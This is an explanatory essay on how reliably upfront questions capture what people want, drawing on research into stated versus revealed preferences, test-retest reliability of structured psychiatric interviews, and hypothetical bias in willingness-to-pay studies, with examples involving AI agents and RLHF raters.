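# How reliably upfront questions capture what people want

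## What upfront questioning is and how its reliability can be judged

Upfront questioning means asking people about their goals, preferences or values before acting for them. Hospitals do this when they record a patient's wishes for future care, streaming services when they ask new users about their tastes at sign-up, and AI assistants when they ask what a user has in mind before starting work. The alternative is to learn from what people do afterwards, such as what they buy, keep or send back. Asking takes little effort and works on the first day, before there is any behaviour to learn from. But it can fail to capture what people want even when everyone involved is honest.

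Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent may well buy a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover. The traveller meant the instruction but didn't think to rule out the layover. A human travel agent who had asked beforehand what mattered most would have been told "price" and might have bought the same ticket.

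A stated preference is what a person says they want, whether in an answer, a rating of importance or a written instruction like the traveller's. A revealed preference is what a person's choices suggest they want. If this traveller paid extra for short connections on the last five trips, those purchases suggest a preference that the instruction left out. Reliability is how far the same question gets the same answer when asked again under similar conditions. Researchers usually check it with a test-retest design, in which they question the same people on two separate occasions. Validity is how far an answer matches what the questioner wants to measure, such as a later choice.

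An answer can be perfectly reliable and still invalid. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the word "helpful". In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare AI responses and developers train a model on the results. One rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and a third looks for something they can act on. Each may keep to the same reading for months and so do very well on a test-retest check. But a developer who wanted to know how supportive the responses were would learn from the first rater how informative they were. The traveller would be just as consistent, answering "the cheapest" all ten times if asked ten times.

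### How an answer can fail

An answer may not match what the person wants for at least six reasons. People may not know what drives their own choices, may not have formed a preference yet, or may have one they can't put into words. They may also misreport their preference or change their minds later, or the listener may misunderstand them. Distinguishing these reasons helps because they have different remedies. Better wording fixes a misunderstanding, for example, but does very little for someone who has no preference yet.

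The best-known evidence that people cannot see what drives their choices comes from a study described in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Under the guise of a consumer survey, interviewers asked 52 passers-by in a store which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality, and why. The pairs were identical, yet people preferred the right-most to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked about it directly. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by finding a plausible theory of why anyone would make it, rather than by inspecting the process that led to it. Their explanations are therefore right when the real influence is noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it is neither.

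How much of this applies to upfront questions is open to dispute. A philosophy article, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that the stocking case tests whether people know what caused their decision, not whether they can observe themselves deciding. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) is a more direct challenge. In its studies, Americans made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, or pairs of films, with each option described by nine attributes such as size or nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had put on each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and the weights a computational model estimated from the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 would be a perfect match. Around half the people choosing homes had relied on a single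 attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. Outside observers who saw all of a person's choices guessed the weights less accurately than the person reported them.

So people seem to report fairly accurately on the sort of thing a form asks about, which doesn't include left and right. However, these participants reported their weights after making 100 choices in a row, while somebody filling in a sign-up form reports before making any.

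The order matters a good deal if the preference does not exist until someone asks for it. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, thinks this is often the case, and compares preferences to baseball pitches as an umpire in a joke describes them: "They ain't nothing till I call them." A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, so the form of the question shapes it.

The classic demonstration took place in a casino. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, set up a game at the Four Queens in Las Vegas and analysed the play of 44 people who had bought chips with real money. The bets came in pairs, a fairly safe one and a long shot, with the same average value. In one pair the safe bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips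 and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips a go on average:

$$\frac{11 \times 12 - 1 \times 24}{12} = \frac{2 \times 79 - 10 \times 5}{12} = 9$$

For each pair of bets, players first chose whether to play the safe bet or the long shot. Later they saw each bet on its own and named the lowest price at which they would sell it, under rules that made an honest price the most profitable one. Anyone with a settled preference should rank the two bets the same way both times. But players who had chosen the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot in 185 of 229 cases (81 per cent). Those who had chosen the long shot put a higher price on the safe bet in only 10 per cent of cases.

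Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that a question about price draws attention to the amount on offer. The player starts from 79 chips and doesn't adjust down far enough, but relies more on the odds when choosing between bets. The experiment also included losing bets, where the same habit should make people too eager to get rid of the long shot. It did, which rules out a simple preference for asking high prices.

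According to Slovic, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this result, with thirteen possible flaws in mind, but still found the reversals. Later researchers eliminated them in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, none of which an intake form has. Slovic's claim is about complex and often unfamiliar decisions, such as those about jobs, homes and surgery, so it would be a stretch to apply it to familiar preferences such as a favourite ice cream.

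Other people know what they want but can't write it down. Ellis and Huang tested this with 267 adults in the United States, who made 13 choices between lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, and then made 13 new choices. An agent given only the earlier choices predicted 74 per cent of the new ones, and an agent given only the written instructions predicted 71 per cent. The same AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, predicted 65 per cent with no information about the person, so the instructions added six points and the choices added nine. When the model wrote the instructions itself, using the person's earlier choices, the score was 73 per cent. Evidently text can convey most of the information, but people's own text conveyed less of it. Their instructions averaged 239 characters against the model's 1,546, so part of the shortfall may reflect a lack of effort rather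 than inability. For 28 per cent of participants, the written instructions predicted the new choices better than the earlier choices did.

Respondents may misreport what they want. A respondent with no opinion may supply one to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, as Ghafouri and colleagues recount from survey research, and the distribution of answers changes dramatically when the survey adds an "I don't know" option. People also name prices they would not pay when the money is real, a gap economists call hypothetical bias.

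A later change of mind can be quite regular. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, work through the case of a person who gives everything in the future half the weight of the present. Some investment costs this person 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit one period later. From a distance, cost and benefit both lie in the future, and the plan looks good:

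$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(4) + \tfrac{1}{2}(6) = +1$$

On the day itself the cost is present and counts in full:

$$-4 + \tfrac{1}{2}(6) = -1$$

The person who sincerely said yes in advance now declines, and will do so every time. Only the date has changed.

The raters' "helpful" was misunderstood, and the flight story can also be read as a misunderstanding. The traveller meant the cheapest flight that a sensible person would take, but the agent considered only the price.

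### Three yardsticks

The simplest way to test an answer's reliability is to ask the question again. Philip Converse did this with political opinions and published the result in 1964. According to Ghafouri and colleagues' summary, people questioned months apart gave essentially random answers on several issues. Researchers can't infer what people want from such answers. They often measure agreement between two rounds with kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. High agreement rules out noise but little else, since people can misread a word the same way twice or repeat a habitual lie. Low agreement can mean either that the answers were unreliable or that people's preferences changed. Someone who has had a child since the first interview may really want different flights.

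Agreement with later choices is a harder test, and it is what most people mean when they ask whether an answer was any good. The score means little unless we know how well a guess would have done. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, the agent with written instructions predicted 95 per cent of choices on the easy questions, where one lottery was clearly or far better, and 66 per cent on the hard ones. The 95 per cent reflects how similarly people choose on easy questions at least as much as how well they described themselves.

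The remaining test is to show the person what came of their answer and ask whether it is what they wanted. The long layover fails this test at once. But hindsight is unreliable. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own views. Writers who believe they had a free choice tend to move towards the position they argued for, as happened here. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, the participants reported their new opinion as the old one. Someone who has lived with a decision for a while may come to approve of it in the same way, and sincerely remember having wanted it all along.

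### Choices as an imperfect standard

Checking people's answers against their choices assumes that the choices reflect what they want. Beshears and colleagues dispute this for a large class of cases. They distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. Their best evidence comes from retirement savings plans at four American companies. When new workers had to sign up, between 25 and 43 per cent had joined six months after being hired. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86 and 96 per cent were enrolled at the same point. If enrolment simply revealed what workers wanted, the default would have to have changed how much they wanted to save for old age.

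Passive choice of this kind is one of five warning signs on their list. The others are complexity, lack of personal experience, marketing by third parties, and trade-offs between now and later. New credit card holders pay about four times as much in fees as experienced ones, but this is unlikely to mean that beginners want to pay late fees. In a survey of American smokers, 70 per cent said they wanted to quit, and 41 per cent had stopped for at least a day in the past year and started again. Most of these smokers chose each cigarette but did not want to keep smoking. Choices also depend on what is available. A traveller who takes a flight with two stops may have found no other.

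Economists have traditionally judged what people want by what they do, because behaviour has consequences that talk mostly lacks. Beshears and colleagues accept that nobody should take self-reports at face value, but think it strange to work out a person's real interests without considering that person's own view of them. They are also wary that anyone who may overrule people's choices in the name of their true interests has a good deal of power over them. They would have governments give only advice that people are free to ignore, and only where several measures of what people want agree. These limits seem about right for software acting on a user's behalf as well.

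### Reading a gap between words and choices

A person's lack of self-knowledge is only one possible explanation for a gap. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which compares the priorities people state for AI responses with the ratings they give, sets out several others. The researcher's measure of a priority may not match what the person meant by the word. Averaging may create or hide a pattern. Or the person may want different things in different situations, so no single summary could have been correct.

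Random error also creates a gap between people's answers and their choices, and the size of that gap can be calculated. If the errors in the two are independent, the expected correlation between them is at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For example, if answers have a reliability of 0.5 and choices have a reliability of 0.8, the ceiling is √0.4, or about 0.63, even for people who want exactly what they say they want. A study that finds a correlation of 0.5 under those conditions has found fairly good agreement, even though the correlation looks low.

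Where the noise is small, it is worth asking what people would have chosen without the suspected distortion. At one company in Beshears and colleagues' review, two thirds of the workers surveyed said they were saving too little. A third of those planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did, so the answers were nearly worthless as forecasts. But when another firm required new workers to choose, with no default, enrolment was between the opt-in and automatic rates, slightly nearer the automatic one. The comparison is only suggestive, because these were different workers answering a somewhat different question. Still, it is evidence against assuming that the surveyed workers' inaction showed what they wanted and that their answers did not.

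## Structured psychiatric interviews repeated on the same patients

For more than half a century, psychiatrists have been checking whether two interviews with the same patient lead to the same diagnosis. Most mental disorders have no diagnostic blood test or scan, so the diagnosis depends on what the patient says and how the interviewer interprets it. The questions are about symptoms rather than wishes, but the results show in unusual detail how much people's answers to prepared questions vary from one week to the next, and why.

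### From free conversation to fixed questions

In the 1970s a joint American and British project found that psychiatrists in the United States diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than their British colleagues, who were more likely to diagnose mood disorders. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one of a series of poor results going back to the 1950s. In 1974 Robert Spitzer and Joseph Fleiss re-analysed the earlier studies and concluded that the reliability of psychiatric diagnosis "is not good".

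Two psychiatrists who each had a free conversation with the same patient might disagree because they asked about different things or judged the same answers by different standards. The American Psychiatric Association put explicit criteria for nearly every disorder into the 1980 edition of its diagnostic manual, the DSM-III, to make the standards uniform, and researchers wrote structured interviews to make the questions uniform. *Does method matter?*, a study of structured interviews with psychotic patients, recounts how Spitzer argued for standardising the assessment in a polemical paper called "Are clinicians still necessary?"

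Spitzer also helped develop the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID), on which work began in 1983. *User's Guide for the SCID-5-RV* (First, Williams and colleagues, 2015) describes how a clinician or trained mental health professional conducts the interview. The interviewer first lets the patient describe how the current episode developed, then works through modules on mood, psychosis, anxiety and so on, rating each DSM criterion in turn. Major depression, for example, requires either low mood or loss of interest. If the patient has had neither, the interviewer skips the questions about sleep, appetite and concentration. The SCID is only semi-structured, because the interviewer can ask follow-up questions and has to judge whether an answer meets the criterion.

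The World Health Organization's Composite International Diagnostic Interview (CIDI) relies less on judgement. Survey staff without clinical training can read out the questions as written, and a computer applies the diagnostic rules to the answers, as *Implementing the World Mental Health Survey Initiative in Portugal* describes. Everyone answers screening questions, and a "yes" to one leads to the section on the disorder it screens for.

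This branching saves time, but respondents can notice the pattern. In pilot work for a large American survey, some people realised after a few sections that answering "no" to the first question made the interview much shorter. According to the National Comorbidity Survey's *NCS-R Screener notes to all users*, the designers therefore moved all the screening questions to the beginning, before anyone could learn this. Interviewers read them at about two words a second instead of the usual three. They also asked respondents to commit to taking the interview seriously, and ended the interview for the roughly 0.5 per cent who refused.

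The wording needed as much work. The usual panic question asked about sudden fear "in situations where most people would not be afraid". Someone who had woken at night with a pounding heart, convinced they were dying, might well say no, because they took the attack itself to be the situation, and most people would be afraid of that. The designers deleted the phrase and added a second version of the question for people who said no, since some remembered their attacks as physical sensations rather than as fear.

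### How kappa corrects for chance

Suppose that 100 patients each have two interviews, and that each round of interviews leads to 30 diagnoses:

| | Diagnosed at second interview | Not diagnosed at second interview | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed at first interview | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Not diagnosed at first interview | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The interviews agree on 80 of the 100 patients. But two interviewers who handed out 30 diagnoses each at random would also agree quite often. They would both diagnose 9 per cent of patients (0.3 × 0.3) and both clear 49 per cent (0.7 × 0.7), which makes 58 per cent agreement by chance. Kappa is the observed agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that it could have been:

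$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.52$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Even with 80 per cent agreement, a third of the people diagnosed at the first interview (10 of 30) do not receive the diagnosis again at the second.

Researchers disagree about whether 0.52 is good enough. Spitzer and Fleiss called a kappa satisfactory only above 0.7. Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013) tested the manual's fifth edition in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, and labelled anything from 0.40 to 0.59 "good". Boberg and colleagues suspect that this lowered standard is part of why people believe the problem has been solved.

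### What happens at the second interview

The largest recent estimate for structured interviews comes from a review by Weiyi Xie and colleagues at McMaster University, published in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026. The review pooled 46 studies with 8,146 adults and found a kappa of 0.69 (HealthDay, 2026). At that kappa, six or seven of the 30 people first diagnosed in the example above would lose the diagnosis, instead of ten.

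Reliability varied a lot around the average, and sampling error explains little of that variation (I², the share it doesn't explain, was 93 per cent). Kappa was 0.72 for substance use disorders and 0.65 for mental disorders. It was highest for opioid use disorder, at 0.81, and lowest for psychoses unrelated to mood, at 0.55. Laura Duncan, the review's senior author, thinks structured interviews work better for conditions with clear behaviours or timelines than for those that depend on personal experience and interpretation. The opioid figure fits her explanation, but the figures for bipolar disorder (0.74) and hallucinogen use disorder (0.59) fit it less well.

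In a much smaller study, *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* (2020), Hoyer, Voss and colleagues interviewed 60 people twice, on average nine days apart, using a German interview related to the CIDI. The second interviewer did not know the first one's results. Kappa, which measures agreement between the two interviews, was between 0.70 and 0.85 for most disorders and 0.90 for post-traumatic stress disorder. It was only 0.29 for social anxiety disorder (the original abstract gave 0.30, but a published correction confirmed 0.29).

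The two interviews agreed about social anxiety in 80 per cent of cases, as in the worked example, but the diagnosis was rarer here. Interviewers gave it to 12 people the first time and 8 the second, with 4 people in both groups. With so few diagnoses, chance alone produces 72 per cent agreement, which leaves little room for agreement above chance. Kappa therefore tends to be lower for rare conditions even when the raw agreement is the same, so comparing kappas between a clinic and the general population can mislead. The small number of cases also makes the kappa estimate very imprecise, and its confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.59.

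Still, 55 of the 60 people answered the screening question about social anxiety the same way both times, for a kappa of 0.83. All 12 people whose diagnosis changed had said yes to it in both interviews. Their answers usually differed on a later detail, such as how long the anxiety had lasted or whether they avoided the situations they feared, and nine of the 12 differed on a single criterion. The diagnosis requires every criterion on a long list, so one changed answer is enough to remove it.

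Recovery cannot explain the lost diagnoses either, because they covered the person's whole life. Anyone who had ever met the criteria for social anxiety disorder would still qualify nine days later. At least one of the two interviews must therefore have been wrong about each of the eight people who lost the diagnosis.

Some of the errors also ran in one direction. Ten people said yes to the opening question about persistent depression at the first interview and no at the second, and nobody moved the other way. On mania, eleven people went from yes to no and three from no to yes. Random slips would go both ways in roughly equal numbers. People may have been saying no to shorten the interview, as the American survey's designers had noticed. It took just over two hours on average, and people coming back for another one knew which answers led to more questions. They were more consistent about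 dates. For most disorders, they gave nearly the same age for their last symptoms in both interviews, though their estimates of how many years they had been affected varied more.

### A second listener and a second interviewer

Researchers often measure the reliability of a psychiatric interview by having a second clinician make a diagnosis from a recording of it. *Method Matters* (Chmielewski, Clark and colleagues, 2015) compared this method with repeating the interview, using psychiatric patients assessed with the SCID. The mean kappa was 0.80 when a second rater listened to a recording and 0.47 when a different interviewer questioned the patient afresh.

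A rater who listens to a recording hears the same questions and answers as the original interviewer, so the two can disagree only about how to rate the answers. A new interviewer may also follow up on different points, and the patient may remember or describe things differently. Kappa was 0.20 short of perfect agreement with recordings and 0.53 short with new interviews. Subtracting the first gap from the second suggests that more than half of the disagreement between interviews came from differences in the questions and answers rather than in the rating. This estimate is rough, because kappas don't strictly add up and only 49 patients were in the recording group, against 218 who had a second interview. Recordings may also inflate agreement, because a listener who hears the interviewer skip the rest of a section can tell what the interviewer had concluded.

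The second figure is more likely lower because of the exchange between interviewer and patient than because patients really changed. Some may have changed between interviews, but the symptoms patients reported on questionnaires were highly stable, and changes in those symptoms were unrelated to changes in diagnosis.

The choice of method also helps explain why kappa for schizophrenia was 0.57 in Spitzer and Fleiss's analysis, 0.81 in the DSM-III trials and 0.46 in the DSM-5 trials. The manual did not necessarily get worse. In the DSM-III trials, two clinicians rated the same interview for a third of the patients, and the reliability studies for DSM-IV relied heavily on videotapes. For DSM-5, Regier and colleagues had two clinicians see each patient separately, and did not exclude people who had several disorders or an unclear clinical picture. As they expected, kappa was lower, at 0.28 for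 major depression and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder, although it reached 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder. Results also differed between hospitals, with a kappa for bipolar I disorder of 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio.

Raters matter too. Boberg and colleagues gave written cases, instead of live patients, to 1,038 doctors in 19 countries. Each doctor diagnosed one or two of the nine cases. Two doctors who read the same case agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. Corrected for chance with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle many raters, agreement was 0.48. While 94 per cent recognised the case of bipolar disorder, only 37 per cent chose schizophrenia for a patient designed to have it, and 41 per cent chose obsessive-compulsive disorder. The doctors' experience made no significant difference.

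Despite having identical information, these doctors did far worse than the clinicians who listened to SCID recordings. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the doctors were choosing from 30 diagnoses and four of the nine cases were on the schizophrenia spectrum, which is notoriously hard to diagnose. But nobody had told the doctors to go through the criteria one by one, as a SCID rater must. Some seem to have focused on a striking symptom, such as an obsession, and given too little weight to signs of psychosis.

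### The case for structure

Defenders of structured interviews say they were designed to solve this problem. *Implementing the semi-structured interview Kiddie-SADS-PL into an in-patient adolescent clinical setting* notes that clinicians from the same discipline in the same clinic often failed to agree on a diagnosis, even when they had identical information. Zimmerman (2015), in *Does the Adequacy of Clinicians' Diagnostic Practice in Routine Clinical Settings Matter?*, discusses evidence that clinicians working without a structured interview do not check thoroughly whether a patient meets all the criteria. A fixed list of questions at least ensures that they ask about them.

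Structured interviews probably improve reliability, but comparisons between studies can't show by how much when their patients are so different. Major depression had a kappa of 0.77 in Hoyer and colleagues' structured interviews and 0.28 in Regier and colleagues' ordinary ones, but most of that difference may come from who was interviewed. Hoyer and colleagues recruited volunteers, more than half of them university students, and interviewers easily agree when someone has no disorder. Regier and colleagues' patients were already attending psychiatric clinics. When Chmielewski and colleagues used a structured interview with psychiatric patients, their retest figure of 0.47 was not much better than the typical DSM-5 result. Yet *Psychiatric comorbidities in hoarding disorder* cites retest kappas of at least 0.75 for the newer SCID-5 in depression, bipolar disorder and psychosis.

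Whether an interview is structured also affects which diagnosis a patient gets. *Inter-Rater Reliability between Structured and Non-Structured Interviews Is Fair in Schizophrenia* (Rocha Neto, Moreira and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies in which patients had both kinds of assessment, and found that agreement between the two had a kappa of only 0.41 for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. This doesn't show which assessment was right.

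Nordgaard, Sass and Parnas (2012), in *The psychiatric interview*, object to fully structured interviews on more basic grounds. They argue that patient and interviewer have to work out together how to describe an experience the patient may never have put into words, so the patient can't simply report a ready-made symptom. If so, asking identical questions makes interviews uniform partly by removing the conversation that would have shown what the patient meant. The panic question lends their view a little support, since its designers discovered the flaw by finding out how patients thought of their attacks. But it also shows that a fixed question can incorporate what interviewers learn from such conversations.

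### Checklists and second opinions from the family

In research on children, long interviews don't produce more dependable answers than forms that people fill in by themselves. Boyle, Duncan and colleagues (2023), in *Problem checklists and standardized diagnostic interviews*, assessed the children of 737 parents twice with both methods. The retest kappa for behavioural problems was 0.67 with interviews and 0.70 with checklists, for attention problems 0.64 and 0.66, and for emotional problems 0.61 and 0.65. Agreement between the two methods averaged 0.61, almost as high as agreement between repeated uses of the same method. Both identified children who were receiving clinical care or medication about equally well. Boyle and colleagues recommend checklists as a cheaper option for surveys of common childhood disorders, and note that a checklist score can also show how severe a problem is.

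Who answers matters much more. Duncan, Georgiades and colleagues (2018), in *Psychometric Evaluation of the Mini International Neuropsychiatric Interview for Children and Adolescents*, interviewed 283 young people aged 9 to 18 and, separately, their parents, and repeated the interviews one to two weeks later. Retest kappas ranged from 0.33 to 0.79, depending on the disorder, the sample and who was answering. The average kappa between parent and child was just 0.20. A parent may not know about a teenager's private fears, and a teenager may not think of constant arguments as a problem. Both can give much the same account a week later and still disagree with each other.

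### From symptoms to goals

Much of this applies directly to questions about what people want. A company might check its intake form by having two employees read the same completed forms and compare their conclusions. This is the recording method, and the employees can agree very closely about answers that the customers would not give again. The company has to ask the customers a second time to learn whether their answers stay the same.

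A form that turns twenty answers into "cautious" or "adventurous" can move somebody from one category to the other because of a single changed reply, just as one criterion accounted for most of the changed social anxiety diagnoses. Keeping the score or the individual answers avoids this. Branching forms also risk losing information, because a hasty "no" to an early question skips all of its follow-ups. Users who want to get started, like tired survey respondents, have a motive to say no because it gets them through the questions sooner.

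The difference between diagnosing a disorder and finding out what someone wants matters most, however, when answers conflict. A psychiatrist can check a patient's denial of ever having been manic against hospital records, relatives' accounts or the later course of the illness. There are no comparable records of what somebody wants, and past choices are a doubtful substitute, as the case of the retirement plans showed. A changed answer may also reflect a real change in what the person wants, whereas a changed answer about whether someone has ever had a disorder must involve a mistake.

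Relatives' answers also carry different weight for symptoms than for wants. When a mother reports symptoms that her son denies, she may have noticed something he missed, and a clinician has good reason to look into it. If she contradicts him about what he wants to do after leaving school, she may know him well, but she may also be describing what she wants for him.

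## Stated preferences tested against choices with real money

Economists ask people what they would pay for something, sell the same thing for real money, and compare the two amounts. Purchases are an imperfect standard for what people want, as all choices are, but having to pay gives people a reason to think about their answer that a survey question doesn't.

Companies want to know what people would pay because they have to plan a price before they have a product to sell. Governments want to know the same about things nobody sells, such as a clean coastline. The problem became pressing after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, when lawyers had to put a price on protecting Alaska's wildlife, according to Crane's *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to spend* (2018).

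### How to find a real price

A buyer who has to pay whatever price they name will name a low one. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) describes a lottery that removes this motive. Suppose a lamp is worth $20 to a shopper. The shopper names a price, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the named one, the shopper has to buy the lamp at the drawn price. Otherwise there is no sale. The shopper does best by naming $20, because naming $30 risks having to buy the lamp for $25, and naming $10 risks missing the chance to buy it for $15.

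Researchers get the hypothetical price by asking the same people, or a similar group, the same question without requiring anyone to pay. They then measure hypothetical bias by dividing the average hypothetical price by the average real one. A ratio of 1 means the answers were accurate on average, and a ratio of 1.5 means people overstated what they would pay by an average of 50 per cent.

### How much people overstate

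In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) collected 83 ratios of what people said they would pay to what they actually paid, drawn from 28 studies. The mean ratio was 2.60, but the median was 1.35. If people say they would pay $26, the mean suggests they would actually pay $10, and the median suggests about $19.

The mean is far above the median because a ratio cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, and a few studies found very large ones. The ten largest averaged 10.3, while the other 73 averaged 1.54. Those ten are an eighth of the comparisons but make up almost half of the total used to calculate the mean. Murphy and colleagues could not work out what the extreme cases had in common, and thought it premature to dismiss them as outliers. The median is therefore the better guess about a new survey, but it has perhaps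 a one in eight chance of being badly wrong.

Overstatement also grew with the amount. Murphy and colleagues' model predicts that an average stated amount of $10 will be about right, while one of $32.50 will be twice the real price. Part of this is probably arithmetic, since exaggeration itself makes a study's stated amounts larger. Schmidt and Bijmolt used the real price instead, and found that an extra $100 was associated with a ratio of stated to real price only about 2 per cent higher.

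Later reviews have covered more studies, but their estimates differ. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, analysed 131 studies and, by Crane's account, found that people said they would spend almost twice what they actually spent. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* also reports a factor of two, based on 462 observations from 87 studies. Schmidt and Bijmolt analysed 77 studies and estimated the overstatement at 21 per cent.

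Their figure is lower partly because they looked only at things people buy for themselves and left out public goods, such as nature reserves. Saying you would give a lot to a good cause makes you look generous, which gives you a reason to exaggerate that you don't have when asked about shampoo. *Do we say what we do?* (Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that found a clear bias for a morally charged public good and none for an ordinary private one.

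Schmidt and Bijmolt averaged the logarithms of the ratios, which gives extreme cases less influence on the result. If people in one study say they would pay double what they actually pay, and people in another say half, the ordinary mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which looks like overstatement. The mean of the two logarithms is zero, which corresponds to a ratio of 1. They also dropped two extreme comparisons, including one in which people said they would pay $109 and paid $12.

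Even the "real" prices come from experiments, often in a classroom set up to look like a shop. Wuyang Hu takes them "with a grain of salt" because participants sometimes know that somebody is watching. Hu thinks the true gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay may be larger.

### Direct questions and imaginary shopping

Marketing textbooks warn against asking people directly what they would pay. The usual alternative is to have them choose repeatedly between products that differ in price and other features, with the option of buying nothing. A statistical model then estimates the most each person would pay rather than go without the product. This looks more like shopping and should draw less attention to the price.

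Yet Schmidt and Bijmolt found that imaginary choices did worse than direct questions. For everyday goods, their model predicts that direct questions overstate what people will pay by 9 per cent and imaginary choices by 19 per cent. For specialty goods, which take a lot of effort to choose, the figures are 28 and 40 per cent. One explanation they offer is that people make the first choice more or less at random and then stick to it for consistency. The answers would then look like a firm preference even though people had formed it during the survey.

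Murphy and colleagues and Penn and Hu both found less bias with choice questions, which seems to contradict this. But their reviews included public goods, and Murphy and colleagues counted a simple yes or no to a stated price as a choice, whereas Schmidt and Bijmolt count it as a direct answer. So the disagreement is partly about labels. The conflicting results still suggest that making a hypothetical question look like a purchase doesn't guarantee that people will treat it as one.

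### Warning people about the bias

One remedy is to warn respondents before asking the question that people tend to say they would spend more than they really do, and to ask them to answer as if the money were real. Economists call this "cheap talk", a term from game theory for talk that commits nobody to anything.

Cummings and Osborne (1996), in *Valuing Environmental Damages with Stated Preference Methods*, tried a two-page script that took about five minutes to read aloud. Their participants first spent up to an hour earning money in a trading game, so that they would think of it as their own. Each group then voted on whether everyone in the room should give $10 to a cause. In some groups the vote was real, and if more than half said yes, everyone had to pay. Other groups voted as they would if it were real, with or without hearing the warning first. The table gives the percentage who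 voted yes:

| Cause | Hypothetical vote | Real vote | Hypothetical vote after warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature reserves in Georgia | 42.6 | 25.3 | 27.0 |
| Water-safety guide for households in Albuquerque | 46.4 | 29.7 | 34.5 |
| Rainforest in Costa Rica | 68.3 | 48.9 | 48.5 |
| Walking and cycling path in Atlanta | 21.6 | 24.5 | Not tried |

The warning brought the hypothetical votes on three causes close to the real ones. The hypothetical votes on the path showed no bias, for reasons Cummings and Osborne could not explain, so they didn't try the warning there. Doing so would have been a good test of whether the warning makes people more accurate or just more reluctant, since a warning that corrects bias should leave unbiased votes unchanged.

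Experience with real payment worked about as well as the warning. Some groups voted hypothetically on one cause, then for real on the same cause, and then hypothetically on a different one. In that last vote, 28 per cent said yes to the nature reserves and 22 per cent to the water guide, and neither figure differed significantly from the real votes. People signing up for a new service have not had this kind of experience.

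### Correction or just lower numbers

Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, reviewed 67 studies and found that the warning lowers stated values by about 20 per cent on average. Whether that helps depends on how much people overstated. If they stated twice what they would actually pay, a 20 per cent cut still leaves the stated value at 1.6 times the real one. At Murphy and colleagues' median of 1.35, the same cut gives 1.08, which is nearly right. If people were already accurate, the cut makes their stated values 20 per cent too low.

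The warning doesn't seem to lower all answers equally, however. Penn and Hu found that it had more effect where the bias was larger, as a correction should. It can still fail where the bias is severe. Murphy, Stevens and Weatherhead (2004), in *Is Cheap Talk Effective at Eliminating Hypothetical Bias in a Provision Point Mechanism?*, asked students in Massachusetts to contribute between $3 and $30 towards trail signs on a nearby mountain. Only 3 per cent agreed when they had to pay, against 32 per cent when they didn't. The warning brought hypothetical answers into line with real ones for the larger amounts. But half of the warned students who were asked for $3 or $6 still said yes, compared with 11 per cent of those who had to pay the same amounts. Perhaps people don't think they would exaggerate about such a small sum, and so assume that the warning doesn't apply to them.

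Many tests of the warning never charge anyone, so they can't show whether it makes answers more accurate or only makes people more reluctant to say they would pay. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga (2025), in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, examined 12 studies of its effect on hypothetical choices. Three found it effective, four had mixed results and five found that it didn't work. The three that found it effective, which concerned meat, apples and organic food, all compared hypothetical answers with and without the warning. Stated values fell in those studies, which is an improvement only if they were too high to begin with.

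In some studies where the warning didn't work, there may have been no bias to remove. A study of mandarin oranges that included real purchases found none. Another, about extending a local trail, found that the warning made no difference, and its author suspected that there had been no bias there either, as with the path in Atlanta. Xhakollari and colleagues want more studies with three groups, one that answers with the warning, one that answers without it, and one that pays real money.

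Some questions can't be tested with a group that pays real money. Smeele and colleagues surveyed 651 people about organ transplant policies. Those who read the warning said they would pay less to save lives, but not less to improve patients' quality of life. Without real payments for comparison, we can't tell whether the warning made people more realistic about paying to save lives or just more careful about how they sounded.

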